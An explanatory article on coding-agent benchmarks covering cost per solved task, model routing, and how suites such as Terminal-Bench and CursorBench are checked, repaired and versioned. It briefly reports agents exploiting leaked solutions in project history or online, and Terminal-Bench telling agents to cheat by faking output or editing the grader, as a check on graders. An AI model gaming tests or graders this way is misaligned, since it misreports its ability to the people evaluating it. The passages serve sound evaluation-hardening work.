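If an agent solves a share s of its tasks and each attempt costs c on average, each solved task costs c / s. The table applies this formula to some of the scores Cursor has published for CursorBench 4.1, the version current in early December 2026. Its tasks are harder than those in version 3.2: GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% on version 3.2 and 40.9% on version 4.1. The last column assumes each failure costs a developer another $50 of work.

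| Model and effort | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | Cost per attempt, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 27.8% | $0.08 | $0.29 | $36.18 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | $2.36 | $26.94 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | $5.32 | $24.22 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 | $7.10 | $26.62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 63.7% | $6.54 | $10.27 | $24.69 |
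| Sonnet 5.5, max | 54.4% | $8.63 | $15.86 | $31.43 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | $78.48 | $67.46 |

Haiku at low effort has by far the lowest cost per solved task, even though it fails nearly three-quarters of the time. That measure is useful only if failures are harmless and easy to spot. If each failure costs $50, Haiku at low effort becomes one of the worst choices, and Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort becomes the cheapest.

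The break-even cost of a failure is the difference between two models' costs divided by the difference between their success rates. For Haiku at maximum effort and Neon at medium, it is $1.93 / 0.093, or about $21. If a failure costs more than that, Neon is cheaper overall. Raising Neon from medium to high effort saves money only if a failure costs more than about $58. These thresholds are rough because they depend on small differences in score, which Cursor warns may be due to chance.

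Effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Fable 5.2 scores 53.4% at low effort for $4.26. Its maximum setting scores 7.9 points higher but costs about 11 times as much. Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort and Opus 5.5 at high effort have almost the same score, but Sonnet, the smaller model, uses six times as many tokens and costs more than twice as much. Sonnet also takes 199 steps on average, compared with 64 for Opus, so developers probably wait longer for it. The leaderboard doesn't include time, so a team that cares about speed would need to measure it in its own product.

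### Databricks' comparison on its own code

The data company Databricks built a suite to find out whether its engineers could use cheaper models. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that the tasks come from recent human-written changes with good tests. The team rewrote each task description to state the goal without the solution, and checked every task by hand. It also rewrote some tests that would have rejected valid alternative solutions. Tests alone decided whether an attempt passed, because the team had found that model graders reward answers that merely sound right.

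Like Cursor, Databricks found some early scores implausibly high. The transcripts showed that the finished changes were still in the project history, so the team blocked the agents' access to that history.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks at $1.94 per attempted task, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 81% at $2.09. Opus cost about 1.7 times as much per token, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Opus was therefore cheaper per solved task, at $2.23 compared with $2.58 for Sonnet. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost $1.28 per task, and its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from Opus's.

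The harness also affected the cost. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that Opus 4.8 completed 85% of the tasks in the simple harness Pi and 87% in Claude Code, but running it in Pi cost less than half as much. A team trying to save money could therefore change the harness before considering a new model.

Gaba and colleagues grouped the models into three tiers and paid little attention to differences of a couple of points. They also examined logs of their engineers' requests to agents. About a quarter of the requests were simple and about 60% were of medium complexity, yet the default models were always the most expensive. The team decided to send more of the routine work to small models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini, and to recommend GLM 5.2 for everyday programming.

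The method is sound, but the article doesn't report the number of tasks or any margins of error, so it's hard to judge how close the "statistically tied" models are. The tasks are limited to self-contained changes with good tests, which probably favors cheaper models. Databricks sells software for switching between models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need several.

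A smaller company can make the same kind of comparison, but with less certainty. In Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 of 36 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 21, while Opus cost more than twice as much. With one trial per task, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 16 percentage points either way, so Opus could actually be about 13 points better. The result is a good reason to try Sonnet first, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable.

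### Using more than one model

Cheap models often do as well as expensive ones on small, clear tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that develops a framework for building websites, tests models on 21 small tasks with three attempts at each. GLM 5.3 Flash passed 52 of the 63 trials for $3.31, or about 6 cents per success. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at 15 times the cost. But Cursor reports that on the longer, vaguer tasks of CursorBench 4.0, Grok scored 40.4% at high effort and GLM scored 31.1%.

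A team therefore doesn't have to choose one model for everything. Schmidt's team at Cursor uses lighter models for routine work and saves Fable 5 for problems where nobody knows what the solution should look like. A team can also try a cheap model first and use a stronger one only when the cheap one fails. At the CursorBench 4.1 averages, starting with Haiku at maximum effort and passing its failures to Neon at high effort would cost $1.14 + 0.516 × $6.54, or about $4.51 per task, compared with $6.54 for using Neon every time. The saving would be smaller if the tasks Haiku fails also cost more than average to run on Neon. The team also needs a reliable way to recognize failures, such as good tests.

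Switching in the middle of a conversation causes further problems. The new model has to continue from a history full of another model's tool calls, some to tools it doesn't have. It also can't use the text the old model's provider had cached, so its first response is slower and more expensive. Heule and Katz tried summarizing the conversation at the switch, but a summary can lose details that matter in a complex task. They generally recommend staying with one model for a whole conversation, or giving a separate part of the job to a second agent with a fresh context.

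## How a suite is checked, repaired and renewed

Choosing between models this way works only while the suite's tasks are sound. Developers can catch some flaws before adding a task to the suite, but others appear only when a stronger agent attempts the task or when something the task downloads changes.

### Five checks for a new task

It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first, because a task that fails an early one doesn't need the rest yet.

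| Check | Flaw it catches | Flaw it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the reference solution | A broken environment or tests that nothing can pass | Tests that accept only the reference solution |
| Grade an empty solution | Tests that pass whatever the agent does | Tests that accept a poor attempt |
| Grade the same work many times | Tests that fail at random | Tests that are wrong every time |
| Grade a second correct solution | Tests that require the author's own method | Tests that are too weak |
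| Have two experts judge the instruction | Missing or ambiguous requirements | Gaps that both experts fill with the same assumption |

On the Django username task, an empty patch fails the two username tests, as it should, but passes all the password tests. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, and it applies a similar check to each test. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one. That rule would not suit a bug-fix task, where some tests only confirm that old features still work.

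One clean run is weak evidence that a test has no random failures. If a test fails one time in twenty, a single run has a 5% chance of exposing the problem and twenty runs have a 64% chance. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, ran tasks back to back and in parallel, and found failures that had not appeared in single runs.

The second correct solution should come from someone who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution. Two Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, polyglot-c-py and polyglot-rust-c, show why this check matters. Buchanan and colleagues report that agents passed each task 5% of the time. After the maintainers changed only the tests, the pass rates rose to 80% and 67%. An agent can write the second solution, but a person should confirm that it is correct, because otherwise a failure could come from either a strict test or a bad solution.

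None of the five checks does much to show that the tests reject wrong work. Terminal-Bench therefore also tells an agent to cheat, for example by faking the output or editing the grader, and rewrites the tests if the agent succeeds.

A task that passes every check can still break later, when outside software or data it relies on changes. Rerunning the reference solutions every month would catch most such faults at little cost. Kim checked all 113 in DeepSWE for less than a dollar.

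### Which transcripts to read

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. A random sample shows how often the grader is wrong. If 5% of passes are undeserved, 60 randomly chosen passes have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Picking out suspicious results, such as a task that weak agents solve and strong ones don't, is a faster way to find broken tasks.

The sample should include passes, which people tend to skip because nobody complains about them. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard now requires a transcript for every passing trial, and a pass is changed to a zero if the agent found the solution online.

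To find out whether a trial failed fairly, the reader can start from the test that failed and work back to the decision that caused the failure. If the agent did what the instruction asked, the task needs repair.

Transcripts can also reveal a fault that affects the whole suite. Shi reports that the SWE-bench Pro prompt tells agents that the tests are taken care of and that they don't need to write any. In the transcripts Datacurve examined, this instruction discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 from checking their own work. Grading would not reveal the problem, because the verdicts on the resulting code could all be correct.

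### Tasks that nobody solves

Anthropic's warning about tasks with a 0% pass rate depends on the number of trials. Suppose a suite has 5 impossible tasks and 20 fair ones that an agent solves in 5% of trials. After five trials of each task, about 15 of the fair ones will still be unsolved, so most of the unsolved tasks are fair. After 100 trials, each fair task has only a 0.6% chance of still being unsolved, so nearly all the unsolved tasks are impossible.

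Three of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed repair had a pass rate of zero across all the agents tested. After the repairs, every task in the suite was solved at least once, and one of the three, sam-cell-seg, had a pass rate of 53%.

The inference is weaker for a suite designed to be too hard for current models, where an agent's chance on a fair task may really be zero. The best agent solved only 34% of Terminal-Bench 3.0 at its release. Bauer studied its hardest tasks and found that most were solvable. A few were not, although all had passed the earlier checks. In such tasks, the instruction and the tests disagree, or the time limit is too short for the work. A zero on a very hard suite is therefore a reason to investigate a task but not enough to remove it.

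### Maintaining a suite like software

Suite developers have often left known faults in place until scores stopped rising, then started again with a new suite. *Continuous Benchmarks*, by Terminal-Bench's leader Ryan Marten, proposes regular updates instead. Marten thinks developers avoid updates because pointing out flaws could discourage AI companies from adopting their suites, and because users don't want to keep track of many versions. But tasks are now too big for anyone to spot mistakes at a glance. A typical Terminal-Bench 3.0 task has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code.

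Under the proposal, developers release tasks early and treat the leaderboard as a source of bug reports. Every change to a task triggers automatic checks: a scan of the files, runs of the reference solution and an empty solution, trials by strong agents, and an attempt to cheat. When the checks miss a fault, the developers add a check for it.

Agents can do part of the reviewing. Buchanan and colleagues had agents audit all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their figures imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired. This overlap may overstate how well the agents did, because the maintainers used the agents' reports when deciding what to repair. On 34 tasks from another collection, people confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags but also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer. In this system, a person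 must approve any repair that an agent proposes.

Accepting a repair takes judgment, because a mismatch between an instruction and its tests can be fixed by changing either one. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, added the missing requirements to the instructions in its own corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Terminal-Bench team more often loosened the tests, because telling the agent what the grader checks can give away part of the solution. Loosening is usually better when the requirement is arbitrary, such as a function name. The tests for the task query-optimize required the agent to leave the database file unchanged. The team kept this requirement because it was reasonable, and added it to the instruction.

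The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places. Pass rates fell on some tasks. On overfull-hbox, the pass rate dropped from 53% to 37% after the repair, because the old grader was missing part of its reference data and had accepted bad work. Repairs based on user reports will probably raise scores on average, since people complain about unfair failures more than about undeserved passes.

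### What a version number means

Terminal-Bench's version numbers tell users what to do with old results. The examples in this table apply the rules to the Django username task.

| Change | Old trials | New version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that affects the agent | Rerun | 4.0.0 becomes 5.0.0 | Rewording the bug report |
| The grader | Regrade the saved work | 4.0.0 becomes 4.1.0 | Testing another invalid username |
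| Details that don't affect scores | Reuse | 4.0.0 becomes 4.0.1 | Correcting the documentation |

Each task has its own version number, so a change to ten tasks doesn't require rerunning the others. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files that the agent produces and graded them in a separate container, which makes regrading possible.

Version 4.0 came out soon after 3.0 but counts as a major change because it gave every task a new time limit. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes tasks, reports that version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and fixes graders.

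### When scores stop rising

Repairing flawed tasks doesn't make an easy suite hard again. SWE-bench Verified had flawed tasks and had also become easy by the time OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. After six months of slow progress, the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 tasks unsolved. OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks. If the best model failed all 82, it had only about 13 sound tasks left to solve. If it passed 31 of them, the same number of nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, then 51 of its 95 or so failures were still on flawed tasks. Either way, more than half of the remaining failures were poor evidence of the model's ability because the tasks were flawed.

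Saturation also hides differences between models. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the top four entries score between 86.7% and 87.4%, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Claude Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0, which has harder tasks.

Terminal-Bench calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. This rule is strict because even if twelve models each solved a task 99% of the time, there would be only a 55% chance that they all solved it in all five attempts. Only two of the eight tasks removed in version 4.0 were saturated.

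Removing saturated tasks makes each run cheaper, but a suite also needs new tasks that some of the leading agents fail, so that it can tell those agents apart. Anthropic gets such tasks by writing evaluations for features that current models can't handle. When a new model arrives, the results show which of those features have become possible.

When an agent has mastered a task, the product team can move it to a regression suite. Descript, whose agent edits videos, keeps its regression suite separate from the suite it uses to measure quality. A team should move a task only after many successes. An agent that passes 20 trials out of 20 could still have a true pass rate as low as 86%, and if the team assumed 99%, its regression suite would raise false alarms.

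Old tasks with leaked answers can still be useful for checking the harness. Even a model that has memorized the Django username fix will fail the task if the harness's editing tool is broken. But it may pass with a broken search tool, because it can change the right file without searching for it.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, according to Jain. Version 3.0 had editing, refactoring and bug-fixing tasks. Later versions added code review and planning, then instruction following and advanced tool use, and version 4.0 added much longer jobs. The table combines scores from Cursor with older ones from LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a record of past versions. All the models ran at maximum effort except Composer, which has only one effort setting.

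| Model | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 61.2% | 61.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 67.2% | 41.7% |
| Fable 5 | 72.9% | 70.5% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 51.8% |

Fable 5.1's first score was much lower than Fable 5's last, but the two scores come from different versions of the suite. The five models with top-setting scores on both versions 3.2 and 4.0 scored 24 to 28 points lower on 4.0. With a similar drop, Fable 5 would have scored between 42% and 47% on 4.0, so Fable 5.1 is probably better. This estimate is rough because new tasks don't affect every model equally. For example, Composer was two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on version 3.1 and more than five points behind on 3.2.

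Even a small update can change scores. For version 4.1 of its suite, Cursor changed the instruction-following tasks and lengthened the time limit. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%, while Haiku 5.5 at high effort fell from 42.3% to 37.5%. Chance may explain part of these differences. Under Terminal-Bench's rules, the longer time limit alone would have made this version 5.0.

DeepSWE v1.1 also contains a bigger change than its version number suggests. Shi lists three changes: the grader runs separately from the agent, test reports have a standard format, and the project history stops at the commit where the agent starts. Under Terminal-Bench's rules, the grading and report changes would require regrading at most, but trimming the history would require rerunning old trials because it changes what the agent can read. Trimming probably has little effect on scores, since DeepSWE's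 solutions were never in those histories.

The most reliable way to compare scores across two versions of a suite is to run the old agents on the new tasks. This can be expensive. One leaderboard run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Opus 5, and one with Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Rerunning an old agent also becomes impossible once the provider withdraws its model.

The alternative is to keep some tasks unchanged and compare agents on those alone. But with 30 shared tasks, and agents that solve about three-quarters of them, the gap between two agents' scores has to exceed about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. The shared tasks are also the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked or become too easy. A product team has little need for comparisons with last year's agent, so it can usually avoid the problem by running its current agent and the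 proposed replacement on the latest version of the suite.

### Who looks after the suite

After trying several arrangements, Anthropic settled on having a central team own the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. The split makes sense because every team needs the same reliable containers and graders, but the people who deal with customers have a better idea of what the agent should do. Anthropic also encourages product managers and salespeople to submit tasks, using Claude Code to help write the files.

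This arrangement could create a conflict of interest if the team that improves an agent also decides which of its failures are due to broken tasks. That team would have a reason to examine failures more closely than passes and to remove tasks its agent can't solve. Someone outside the product team should approve removals, and the central team can rerun the previous agent after each repair so that a score change caused by the repair isn't mistaken for an improvement in the agent. Terminal-Bench addresses this by working in public, so anyone can see which reports its reviewers accepted and how they changed each task.
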